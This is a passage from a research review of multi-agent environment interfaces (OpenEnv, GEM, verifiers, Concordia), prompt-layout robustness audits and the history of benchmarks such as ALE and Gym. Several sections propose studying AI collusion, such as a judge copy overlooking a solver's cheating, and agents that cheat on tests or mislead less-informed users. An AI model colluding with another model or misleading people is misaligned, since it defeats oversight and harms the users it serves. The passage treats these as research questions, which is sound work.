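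The fixed rival also rules out most of the problems in the previous sections, because it can't retaliate, learn a convention or agree to collude. OpenEnv runs each trial in an isolated container, which makes it easy to study what one agent does with its tools, such as whether it cheats on a test or opens files it doesn't need, but researchers who want two learning agents have to build more of the setup themselves.

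Trenches, a community project that simulates a diplomatic crisis, has five agents that represent states or armed groups and a sixth that oversees them. Its *RL.md*, a design note from before the committee took over, explains that OpenEnv expects one action and returns one reward per step. Trenches therefore packs all six moves into a single structured action. The simulator calculates six rewards, but `step` returns only the one for the agent in training. In the note's sample code, the detailed breakdown of rewards also covers only that agent. If that agent gains by harming another, the harm will appear in the log only if the designer has added the other agent's reward to `state`.

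This workaround keeps the game intact and requires no change to OpenEnv. But the trainer has to unpack the moves and rewards again, and each project that uses the workaround can choose its own format, which loses some of the benefit of a standard.

### GEM's customers and shop assistants

GEM has its own multi-agent interface. Its `step` call uses dictionaries for actions, observations and rewards, as PettingZoo's parallel interface does. Agents can act simultaneously or take turns, either in a fixed rotation or in another order the designer chooses. To add a game, a programmer writes one function for what each agent observes and another for what the actions do.

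Liu and colleagues mention social dilemmas as a reason to support several agents, but demonstrate the interface on customer-service tasks from TAU-bench. One model plays a customer and another plays a shop assistant that can look up orders and products. They tried weak, medium and strong models in both roles on 115 tasks. With GPT-4o, the strongest model, as the assistant, the success rate was 61.7% when GPT-4o also played the customer and 41.7% when Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the weakest, did. With Flash-Lite as the assistant and GPT-4o as the customer, it was 44.3%.

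An assistant's score therefore depends partly on the simulated customer. These models are all old, but the problem is the same one Melting Pot has with its background agents. The task makes it easy to study miscoordination between a user and an assistant who share the goal of completing the request. GEM's separate rewards would also allow a public goods or bargaining game, but someone would have to write it. The demonstration only evaluates existing models, and Liu and colleagues leave training both sides together to future work.

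### Environments that call the agents

Prime Intellect, a company that sits on OpenEnv's committee, added multi-agent support to its verifiers library in August 2026. Prime Intellect's *Multi-Agent Systems in PRIME-RL* describes a design that reverses the usual loop. Instead of agents calling the environment's `step`, the environment is a program that calls the agents. In outline, an environment with a solver and a judge looks like this:

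```
solution = solver.run(task)
verdict  = judge.run(task_about(solution))
```

Each agent's run produces a trace, a record of what that agent did, and the traces from all the agents make up the episode. The designer writes the order of moves in ordinary code, so agents can run one after another, at the same time, or in alternating turns. The designer also chooses which agents learn and assigns rewards to each trace separately.

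The library comes with four multi-agent examples. In one, a judge examines a solution and can overrule an automatic test that rejected it unfairly. In another, a simulated user talks to an assistant, and the user's policy is frozen by default. In a third, two models play Kuhn poker against each other, so the opponent improves along with the learner, unlike the bot in OpenEnv. For games like this, the training software can compare each role's rewards with that role's own past results. Otherwise, a player in a position that usually loses would seem to be playing badly even when it played well.

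In the fourth example, a proposer invents a problem and several solvers attempt it. Solvers earn a reward for correct answers. If r is the share of solvers that succeed, the proposer's reward is

4r(1 − r)

which is 0 when everyone succeeds or everyone fails and reaches its maximum of 1 when half succeed. With four solvers, the proposer earns 0.75 if three succeed and 0 if all four do. Its interests therefore partly conflict with theirs, although this isn't a social dilemma, and neither are the other three examples.

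These examples make some questions about collusion easy to study. A researcher could use copies of one model as both solver and judge, then test whether the judge overlooks cheating more often than a different model would. The traces already record the two agents' work separately. The simulated user makes it similarly easy to test whether an assistant misleads someone who has less information. Studying conflict over a shared resource would require a new environment, but the library allows agents to have separate rewards.

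### Concordia's game master

Google DeepMind's Concordia library has language models interact as in a tabletop role-playing game, where players describe what their characters try to do and a game master describes what happens. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the library's current version works.

If a character in Concordia tries to bribe a guard, the game master decides whether the guard accepts, who notices, and what each character observes next. A designer can leave these decisions to a language model, write them as fixed rules in code, or combine the two. The game master is a configurable entity, like the players, and Concordia assembles both from components such as a memory or a planner.

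In Concordia, many components can supply context when a player acts, but only one chooses the action. Each actor therefore takes exactly one action per step. An engine determines the relative timing of different actors' steps. The simultaneous engine suits traders who all submit orders to a market at once, and the asynchronous engine suits social media. In the sequential engine, the order of turns can be fixed, or the game master can choose it during play.

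Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that allowing one action per step is not restrictive, because a step can represent any amount of time. This is true for an actor on its own, which can make a threat in one step and carry it out in the next. When other actors are present, splitting a move across two steps may let one of them respond in between, and in Chicken this changed who gave way.

Concordia makes it easy to study problems that are hard to express as a list of numbered actions, such as a misleading promise or a negotiation over who does what. An entity can also represent an organisation, such as a company or a court, so a researcher could add a regulator with its own observations and actions to a study of collusion. The two-player games in the previous section had no such regulator. Vezhnevets and colleagues report that Concordia has hosted a contest on cooperation in mixed-motive settings,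 which tested agents in situations they had not met before.

Using a game master gives researchers less control over what the agents are responding to. If the game master's language model lets a bribe succeed in one run and fail in another, a difference in the agents' later behaviour may come from the game master. Coding the outcome as a fixed rule avoids this, but researchers then have to do more of the work that the game master was meant to save them.

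### One world described in numbers or words

A language model needs a description of the game even if all the rules are in code. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, built a survival world called ALEM with one interface for policies trained by reinforcement learning and another for language models. The trained policies receive an image or an array of numbers and choose one of 60 actions. A language model receives a text description with its recent history and its teammates' messages. It must reply with exactly one valid action, and it can add reasoning, a message and private notes. The same environment carries out the actions from both interfaces.

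On the hardest setting, a team of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents earned 17.5% of the available coordination reward without any training in ALEM. The best of the trained policies earned 17.6% after a billion steps. But the language models also received the rules in their prompts, and their results depended on what those prompts included. Gemma 4 31B earned 0.7% when the prompt explained only the original game on which ALEM builds, and 8.8% when it also explained the coordination rules and pointed out what particular targets required.

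Gemma's improvement is unsurprising, since the longer prompt gave it useful information. A harder test is to change only how the information is presented.

### A 76-point drop from the layout of a prompt

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, ran this kind of test on a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players earn 3 each when both cooperate and 1 each when both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. The prompt gave each agent a persona that was strategic and keen to maximise its own payoff. Ye and colleagues wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list, and a table of labels and values, and ran each version 30 times.

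When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted list than with the prose, even though the payoffs and the order of moves were the same.

Against a programmed opponent that always cooperates, an agent earns 3 points per round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose. This is the largest difference possible, so it must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the prose.

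*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of tests by the same team. Cooperation between two GPT-5.2 agents fell from 98.2% with the prose to 23.0% with the list, a drop of 75.2 points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3). The tests also varied how the prompt framed the game, for example in moral terms or as a matter of risk, and how it presented the history of earlier rounds. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. Brackets mark differences that were not statistically significant.

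| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | (9.0) | 8.8 |
| Presentation of the history | 6.2 | (2.7) | (13.8) | (1.0) |

Layout hardly affected DeepSeek. The earlier paper gives DeepSeek's difference as about 1 point rather than 7.7, probably because it compares the same two layouts for every model instead of taking the largest difference. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout doesn't matter. Newer models have replaced all four and may be more or less sensitive to layout, so the result can't be used to estimate how current models behave, but it is a reason to test each one.

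GPT-5.2 looks very cooperative when its persona is written as prose, but looks like a habitual defector when the persona is written as a list. Two runs of a study could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether it cooperates, and the game's formal description would not explain the difference. This also complicates comparisons between models.

### Fixed opponents can hide the effect

Ye and colleagues also measured whether playing against another language model makes the effect of layout larger. For the programmed opponents, they took the absolute change in cooperation between the prose and the list and averaged it over four opponents:

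S_fixed = ¼ (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + |Δ₃| + |Δ₄|)

The opponents were tit-for-tat, a random player, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. For GPT-5.2, the effect against these opponents (S_fixed) was 0.271, compared with 0.752 when two copies of the model played each other. The effect was also larger in self-play for Claude, by 0.462, and for Gemini, by 0.287, but it was smaller for DeepSeek, by 0.088.

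Two live agents probably amplify a small difference because one agent's defection gives the other a reason to defect in the next round. But some of the increase may come from the choice of programmed opponents. An agent whose opponent always defects will probably soon defect too, whatever the layout of its prompt, which lowers the average effect. Even so, an environment that offered only fixed opponents, as OpenEnv's OpenSpiel integration does, would have shown about a third of the effect for GPT-5.2.

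The two papers also include a simulated social network with 100 agents, where Ye and colleagues measured how much agents interacted with others who shared their opinion. When a persona was changed from a list to prose, GPT-5.2 agents made the same choice about whether to post, reply or repost 99.7% of the time, but they chose the same target only 55.1% of the time. With the prose persona, they interacted more with agents who disagreed with them.

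The findings of these audits do not always carry over from one study to another. In the first paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents more posts at a time strengthened the division, while changing how often agents became active had no significant effect. In the second paper, how often agents became active had a significant effect, but the number of posts shown did not. The two studies may differ in other settings, but a reader who used either one to decide which setting to check in the other would have chosen the wrong one.

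### Tools or typed commands

The prisoner's dilemma audits changed what the model read. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) also changed how the model had to reply, by comparing two common ways for a model to use tools. With MCP, the model sees a list of named tools and fills in fields for each one. With a command-line interface, it types a command with options, as a person would at a terminal. A model could search a web shop for "red shoes" either way.

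Earlier comparisons of the two interfaces often also changed which actions the agent could take. Shi and colleagues generated both interfaces from one list of permitted actions and translated every reply into the same internal format before running it. They tested six models in a household simulation (ALFWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and a set of science tasks (ScienceWorld). The table shows scores for some of the models in two of the environments.

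| Model | ALFWorld, command line | ALFWorld, MCP | WebShop, command line | WebShop, MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 20.1 | 59.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 | 78.4 | 61.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.7 | 67.2 | 84.5 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.3 | 95.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 |

Neither interface was better overall. The command line scored higher in ten of the 18 combinations of model and environment, and MCP in the other eight. The 36.6-point gap for Qwen3-14B in ALFWorld is exceptional, since half the gaps were under 4 points and only three were above 7. The choice between MCP and a command line affected most of these models far less than the layout of a persona affected GPT-5.2's cooperation.

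Shi and colleagues also paired 2,004 episodes that started from the same situation under each interface, and found that 94.3% diverged, usually near the beginning. Most of these pairs differed in which action the model chose, not just in whether it wrote the action correctly. The 94.3% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two runs with the same interface diverge, because small random differences can also make runs diverge.

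In another test, they froze an episode at one decision and swapped parts of the interfaces separately. The required reply format could change the rate at which Qwen3-32B failed to produce a usable action in ALFWorld by 84.4 points. That figure averages over mixtures of the two interfaces that an agent would not normally meet, and the same model's final scores differed by only 4.5 points. A method that keeps the model's choice of action and corrects only how the model writes it raised Gemini's score by 0.8 to 9.0 points in all three environments under both interfaces. Agents therefore seem to lose some of their score by writing a workable action badly.

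All these tasks had a single agent. With several agents, one reply that the environment can't read could also affect how the others behave. Suppose two agents play tit-for-tat in a prisoner's dilemma, and the environment treats unreadable replies as defections. One unreadable reply makes the other agent retaliate, and the two then take turns defecting. If another unreadable reply comes from the agent whose turn it is to cooperate, both defect in that round and in every later one. In the log, this would look like a breakdown of trust, even though both agents had only tried to reciprocate. A researcher could tell the difference by recording unreadable replies separately from deliberate defections.

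### Evidence about research agendas

The audits and the MCP comparison are good evidence that an interface can change results when the underlying game or task stays the same. Neither measures what researchers choose to study, because Ye's and Shi's groups picked their questions before they varied the interface.

The history of these libraries offers limited and mixed evidence about that choice. OpenEnv's integration turned two-player games into problems for one learner, and anyone who uses it unchanged will study one learner. But the Trenches developers wanted six agents and found a way to include them. Ten months after OpenEnv's launch, Prime Intellect released its multi-agent interface to solve two practical problems. Fixed tests were rejecting valid solutions, and there were too few tasks at the right level of difficulty. The judge addresses the first problem and the proposer the second,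 so in this case needs shaped the interface rather than the reverse. Neither need had much to do with conflict, which may be why none of the library's four examples is a social dilemma. Counting the environments that people later publish for OpenEnv and verifiers, and how many of them give agents separate rewards, would help show whether people who adopt these interfaces also study the same questions as their designers.

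## How earlier benchmark and tooling standards changed research

OpenEnv is too new to show whether a single-agent interface keeps its users away from multi-agent questions. Older machine learning standards have had more time to affect research, and there is good evidence of what some of them changed.

### Atari games that never vary

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare and colleagues proposed in 2013, lets a program play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600 console. The program usually receives the screen as its observation and points as its reward. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives three reasons why the games suit research: they are varied, people find them challenging, and AI researchers didn't design them, so nobody could build in an advantage for a favourite algorithm. Hundreds of papers used the ALE,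 including the one on DQN, the first algorithm to reach human-level play in a large share of the games.

The console had no source of randomness, so in almost every game the same joystick moves from the start always led to the same result. A program could therefore score well by memorising a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen. Some of the ALE's developers wrote a program called the Brute that does this. It stores every sequence it has tried and the reward each one earned, and one attempt is enough to measure a sequence exactly because the result doesn't vary. It then repeats the best sequence so far, with an occasional random move to look for a better one. In 2015, Bellemare's group reported that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

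Machado and colleagues' remedy, sticky actions, makes the environment sometimes repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one:

- with probability 1 − ς, it executes the agent's new action
- with probability ς, it executes the previous action again

The experiments used ς = 0.25, so if an agent keeps requesting the same new action, that action takes effect immediately 75% of the time and after one extra step 19% of the time. The table shows average scores after 50 million frames of play.

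| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky | DQN, original | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's hardly changed. DQN was therefore not relying on memorised sequences, at least in these five games, and the flaw probably did little damage to results like DQN's. But the flaw could still mislead anyone choosing between methods. In a 2015 study cited by Machado and colleagues, Hausknecht and Stone trained some networks in the unchanging games and others with random disturbances. The first group scored higher in the unchanging games but did much worse once the games varied even slightly.

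Many researchers already knew about the problem, but they fixed it in different ways. Some began each game with a random number of idle steps, which has no effect in Freeway and leaves the rest of every game predictable. Others started from points in a person's game, and Gym varied how long each action lasted. The ALE had standardised the interface but not the experimental rules, so research groups also disagreed about whether an episode ends when the player loses one life or all of them. A standard training run lasts 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play, so authors often compared their scores with published ones instead of rerunning older methods under the same rules.

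The common interface did make the flaw easier to expose and fix. A single test program revealed a weakness that affected hundreds of papers, and a new version of the ALE gave everyone the same fix. But SMAC, released two years later, had a similar weakness. Its starting positions were fixed, and policies that observed little more than the current timestep could win many of its battles.

Sticky actions would also be a poor remedy in many multi-agent games. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with ς = 0.25, a player that tries to return to cooperation after defecting will defect again a quarter of the time. As with unreadable replies, its partner may think the defection was deliberate and retaliate. Machado and colleagues wanted randomness that left the difficulty of each task unchanged, but sticky actions would change the dilemma itself. Random starting positions, which the revised SMAC uses,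 don't interfere with players' choices.

### Gym and the `done` flag

With Gym, Brockman and colleagues put the ALE, board games and robot simulations behind one interface. They promised to give an environment a new version number whenever its behaviour changed, so that old and new scores would not be confused. They also ran a website where users could post results with links to their code. Terry and colleagues counted 669 installable packages that depended on Gym by 2021. *PyFlyt* (2023), which describes a drone simulator, reports more than 5,000 citations of the Gym paper.

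Terry and colleagues compare the 669 packages with just five multi-agent libraries that had large user bases. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 669 include packages that hardly anyone used. They also report that Google Scholar indexed 9,480 new papers discussing multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020. The lack of a common interface did not stop people from studying the subject, although it made learning code harder to reuse and methods harder to compare.

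*Unified Distributed Environment* (2022) describes Gym's plans for multi-agent tasks as still pending six years after Gym's launch. Some programmers fitted two-player games into Gym by switching which player the single agent controlled, but this becomes unmanageable with more players or a changing turn order. PettingZoo, a separate project, provided a multi-agent standard. Its designers copied Gym's style to make it quick to learn for Gym's many users, so the single-agent standard also helped the multi-agent one spread.

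Gym's best-documented fault was its `done` flag, which covered two different events. An episode can end because something in the task has ended it, such as a robot falling over. This is called termination. An episode can also end because the experimenter has set a time limit, which is called truncation. The difference matters because many algorithms learn by bootstrapping, which means updating one estimate with another. Let V(s′) be the current estimate of future reward from the next state, r the reward just received, and γ the discount on later rewards. The estimate for the present state should move towards

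- r, if the task has terminated
- r + γV(s′), otherwise

Code that treats every `done` as a termination records zero future reward both for a robot that has fallen over and for one that is still walking when time runs out. That is correct for the fallen robot, which will receive no more reward, but wrong for the walking one, which would have kept receiving it.

Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, never falls, and discounts with γ = 0.99. Staying upright is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Now suppose that every moment looks the same to the robot and that each episode stops after 100 steps. In one update out of every 100, the faulty code leaves out the future, so the estimate settles where

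V = 1 + 0.99 × (99/100) × V

which gives about 50. The robot undervalues staying upright by half because of a limit that has nothing to do with its task.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. With it, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. They also re-examined Zhang and Sutton's finding that storing too much past experience can badly harm learning. They reproduced the harm in one of Zhang and Sutton's grid tasks. When they then changed only how the learner handled time limits, the amount stored made almost no difference, so the harm in that task had largely been a side effect of the time limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from the correction, especially for simulated robots that often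 reach the limit, and notes that researchers often don't document how they handle it.

Gym recorded why an episode had ended, but only in the extra information that `step` returns, and most users missed it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, more than four years after Pardo and colleagues' paper, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" handled time limits correctly. That tutorial's developers, at Google, had noticed the problem and designed their own interface.

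The maintainers replaced `done` with two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`. They rejected a version that would have let old code keep running, because users would never have learned that their code was wrong. The change still could not make anyone use the flags correctly. The Farama Foundation's *v21 to v26 Migration Guide* suggests that in most cases environment authors can rename `done` to `terminated` and set `truncated` to False. It tells authors whose environments have time limits to read further, but anyone who skipped that advice would have renamed the flag and kept the old error.

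The repair also revealed another gap. When an environment resets itself automatically, the learner needs the last observation from before the reset to estimate V(s′). *Design Decisions*, the documentation for the newer library gxm, says Gymnasium's list of returned values becomes awkward once it has to include that observation. Towers's *Deep Dive* (2025) explains that Gymnasium now supports several ways to reset environments that run in parallel.

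In a multi-agent game, the two flags can determine whether betrayal pays. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the contract example, which pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 3 to a lone defector. The partner cooperates until it sees a defection and then defects forever. With γ = 0.9, endless cooperation is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 and endless defection is worth 10. If the agent can tell that it has reached the last round, its choices there are worth:

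| How the game ends | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Terminated | 2 | 3 |
| Truncated | 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 | 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 |

The termination flag suits a deal between parties that will never meet again, while the truncation flag suits a sample from a long relationship. Towers and colleagues make a similar point about a racing car, which has no reason to avoid a crash just past the finish line if the episode terminates there. A researcher who marks an ongoing relationship as terminated may see agents betray each other at the end and mistake this for a general tendency.

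### Datasets that everyone shares

The common task method predates these interfaces. In the late 1980s, after disappointment with AI, the US defence research agency DARPA and other funders wanted a clearer measure of what their money was achieving. They had researchers work on the same data and scored the results automatically on examples held back from training. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, became the most famous benchmark of this kind when a deep neural network achieved a breakthrough on it in 2012.

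Shared datasets let small groups compete without paying to collect and label their own data, and made it easy to agree on which method was ahead. Researchers also began to publish their test sets, against standard statistical advice. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked when theory suggested they shouldn't.

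Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far research had concentrated on a few datasets. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue, and grouped 26,691 papers into 133 tasks, such as generating images. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. If xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, n the number of datasets, and x̄ the average use per dataset, then

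G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

They multiplied this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 when papers use all the datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one. Suppose ten papers use four datasets, one of them seven times and the other three once each. The differences add up to 36, so G is 36/80 = 0.45, and the correction raises it to 0.60.

By 2020, the median task had a concentration coefficient of 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015. This is slightly less than the difference between ten papers split 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the same papers split 7, 1, 1 and 1. The increase was smaller for language tasks and appeared in only some of the statistical models.

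Researchers often used datasets built for other tasks even when their own task had datasets available. In the median task, people working on that task had created 62.5% of the distinct datasets in use, yet 57.8% of dataset uses in papers involved datasets built for other tasks. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used a dataset made for that purpose. If environments follow the same pattern, building more of them for mixed-motive problems won't be enough to get researchers to use them.

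Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use. Koch and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may therefore let a few powerful institutions shape the field's research agenda, but say testing this was beyond their study. Their figures show which datasets researchers used, but not which questions those researchers would have asked with other datasets. They also give innocent reasons for the concentration. A community has to work on a benchmark for a while to learn whether it is good, and some data are too expensive or private for most groups to collect.

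*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses interviews and computational analysis to trace the dominance of deep learning back to the adoption of benchmarking. In *Position*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks make research that doesn't fit them harder to publish and fund, and that new approaches have to compete with older ones that have had years of tuning. Their main example is machine translation, where neural methods existed by 1997 but statistical methods dominated for many years. As they acknowledge, benchmarks eventually confirmed that the neural methods were better, and those methods also had to wait for more data and computing power. The delay therefore can't all be due to benchmarks.

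Lotfi and colleagues see a particular risk for safety research because, unlike checking whether a system recognised a photograph correctly, testing for safe behaviour requires people to decide first what counts as safe. The designers of a collusion benchmark, for example, have to judge whose losses count.

Attempts at correction have mostly produced more benchmarks. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, opened a track that rewards work on datasets. Koch and colleagues welcome the track but doubt that it will be enough without funding for less wealthy institutions. They also distinguish between adapting a dataset, such as by adding labels, and importing it unchanged. The same distinction applies to environments, where adding separate rewards to a team game would count as adapting it.

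### Ideas that suited the hardware

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but training a network means multiplying large matrices, and ordinary processors are bad at this because data must pass through a single channel to and from memory. Graphics processors, which manufacturers developed for games and animation, can do many simple calculations at once. In 2012, a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

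Software can have a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suit logical rules. Neural networks were cumbersome to write in either, so most people who worked on them used lower-level languages. Hooker argues that rule-based AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted these tools well. But beliefs can also shape the choice of tools, since researchers who already believed in logical rules had good reason to prefer languages that suited them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that hardware design also follows the ideas already dominant in a field, and encourages researchers to create demand for different machines. SMAC's designers likewise chose a single team reward because of what they wanted to study.

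Capsule networks, a design for recognising images, are a more direct test because the algorithm stays the same while the hardware changes. According to a 2019 paper by Barham and Isard, they run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips that are highly optimised for multiplying matrices. This shows that the hardware made them harder to study, but not that they would have succeeded on other chips, and Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to establish. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) faces the same difficulty in warning that hardware built for transformers, the networks behind most language models, may hold back text diffusion, a different way of generating text.

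Changing a multi-agent interface usually takes less money and time than developing a new chip, which Hooker says costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years. The RLlib user whose game had agents with different observation formats got it running by copying a wrapper and deleting a few checks. An interface is therefore more likely to stop people with little time or programming experience, whereas a chip can put an idea out of reach for everyone. Some software limits are harder to work around, though, because no wrapper can recover individual rewards that a team game never calculates.

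### Lock-in and the typewriter keyboard

Economists have long debated whether people can get stuck with an inferior standard. In 1985, Paul David offered the QWERTY keyboard as an example. Typists learned the layout most offices had, and offices bought the layout most typists knew, so QWERTY persisted even after August Dvorak designed a supposedly faster keyboard in the 1930s. Brian Arthur developed the general theory of increasing returns, in which a technology becomes more useful to each person as more people adopt it. If adopters with different preferences arrive in a random order, one technology can gain an early lead by chance that no rival can overcome.

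The theory is easy to apply to interfaces. Suppose a researcher finds a multi-agent interface M more suitable than a single-agent interface G, by an amount d. Each package that works with an interface makes it more useful by r, and the two interfaces have n_M and n_G packages. The researcher will choose G if

n_G − n_M > d/r

If d is 5 and r is 0.1, then once G leads by more than 50 packages, even people who would have preferred M choose G, and whatever they write for it increases the lead. PyFlyt's developers describe something like this, calling Gymnasium an easy choice because its maintainers were actively developing it and other libraries kept adopting it.

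*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) disputed the keyboard example, finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. The main evidence for Dvorak was a 1944 US Navy study. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, the study reported speed gains of up to 75% among retrained typists, but a 1956 government test found QWERTY at least as efficient.

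The Navy study also measured its two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' speeds on their first and last days, but the QWERTY typists' average speeds over their first four and last four days. Suppose typists in both groups start at 30 words a minute and gain one word a minute each day for 20 days. The Dvorak method would record a gain of 19 words a minute and the QWERTY method a gain of 16, although both groups had improved equally.

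Liebowitz and Margolis removed the theory's best-known example, but they did not show that lock-in is impossible. People may keep using a standard because they are trapped or because it works well enough, and we can't tell which from its popularity alone. To show that Gym or SMAC trapped anyone, a researcher would need evidence that an available alternative would have served them better. The `done` flag is a stronger case than QWERTY because researchers had measured the harm and published a remedy by 2017, yet faulty code was still common in 2022. But the standard was not permanently stuck, since the maintainers fixed the interface.

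Wrappers make lock-in less likely. Farama's Shimmy library, for example, converts environments from several other interfaces for use with Gymnasium. In the example above, suppose wrappers let users of either interface run a share w of the packages written for the other. The lead that G needs becomes

d / (r(1 − w))

With w = 0.9, G needs a lead of 500 packages instead of 50. With perfect wrappers, no lead is large enough.

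But w depends on the research question. If the wrappers add all the agents' rewards together, w may be close to 1 for someone studying teamwork but is 0 for someone studying exploitation. Anyone who counts the available wrappers may therefore overestimate how easily researchers can switch to studying conflict.

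## Whether interfaces explain what multi-agent researchers study

The number of wrappers shows which environments researchers could use with little extra work, but finding out which ones they actually use requires going through their papers. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) did this by hand for 75 cooperative MARL papers from 2016 to early 2022.

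The papers used 29 environments, but two of them, SMAC and the MPE particle tasks, supplied 67% of the evaluation data that Gorsane and colleagues recorded. SMAC appeared in 37 papers and MPE in 33. Matrix games, which are small enough to write out as a payoff table, came next with 9, followed by MazeBase, a collection of simple grid games, with 7. The use of machine learning datasets is similarly concentrated.

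In the early years, researchers had few established multi-agent environments, so most wrote their own or adapted MazeBase, which was designed for a single agent. MPE was the most used environment in 2019, and SMAC replaced it in 2020.

This evidence can't show whether research on teamwork has crowded out research on conflict. Gorsane and colleagues also collected papers on other settings but removed them before the main analysis, so their figures would be the same whether the rest of the field had published 25 papers on conflict or 500. MPE also has competitive tasks, and a sample of cooperative papers can't show how often researchers chose them. The filtering was also slightly imperfect, since two of the 75 titles mention competition.

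The paper does show that relying on one benchmark can change results. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC data, which covered four algorithms on 14 maps. QMIX performed best, as Samvelyan's group had reported. On a selection of six maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), QMIX was no better than VDN, an older and simpler method, and VDN learned from less experience. Six is a normal number of maps for a paper to report, so authors could reach either ranking through their choice of maps. This doesn't show whether SMAC changed the questions researchers asked.

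### Counts since 2022

*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 cooperative papers from the rest of 2022. SMAC was still the most used environment by a wide margin, MPE was second, and newer environments had gained few users. Singh and colleagues expected researchers to move to SMACv2, which offers new challenges "through a well-understood interface". A familiar interface may well lead users to move from one benchmark to its successor, but both of these benchmarks are about teamwork.

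Nobody seems to have repeated the count for later years, but there are signs that the pattern has lasted. Papadopoulos and colleagues list the environments in which earlier authors had tested eleven well-known algorithms. Ten had results on SMAC, three of them only on SMAC. In 2026, Tessera and colleagues still included SMAC-style battles and MPE among the popular scenarios they audited.

*Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (October 2026) also tests its method on SMAC, SMACv2 and MPE. It follows earlier papers in its choice of maps and datasets so that the scores stay comparable. Comparability has little to do with SMAC's interface. A researcher who needs to compare a new score with ten published ones would stay with SMAC even if every environment had the same interface.

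### What counts as mixed

*Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) labels 46 benchmarks by the agents' objective. About half (23) are mixed, about 22 are cooperative, and one, a poker benchmark, is competitive. By these labels, researchers have many alternatives to purely cooperative benchmarks. But the paper's table counts each benchmark once, however many papers use it, so it doesn't measure how much researchers study each type.

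Reviewers also use the label "mixed" to mean different things. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) uses it for groups that cooperate internally and compete with each other, as in a football match. Du and colleagues use it more broadly, for games with individual rewards in which cooperative and competitive motives coexist. Hu and colleagues call Google Research Football mixed, although players on the same side may have no reason to exploit one another. They call Gathering cooperative, although it comes from the 2017 paper by Leibo and colleagues that introduced social dilemmas to this kind of research. Melting Pot does not appear in their table. Counting the benchmarks that can represent a social dilemma would require checking each benchmark's reward functions.

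### The missing measurement

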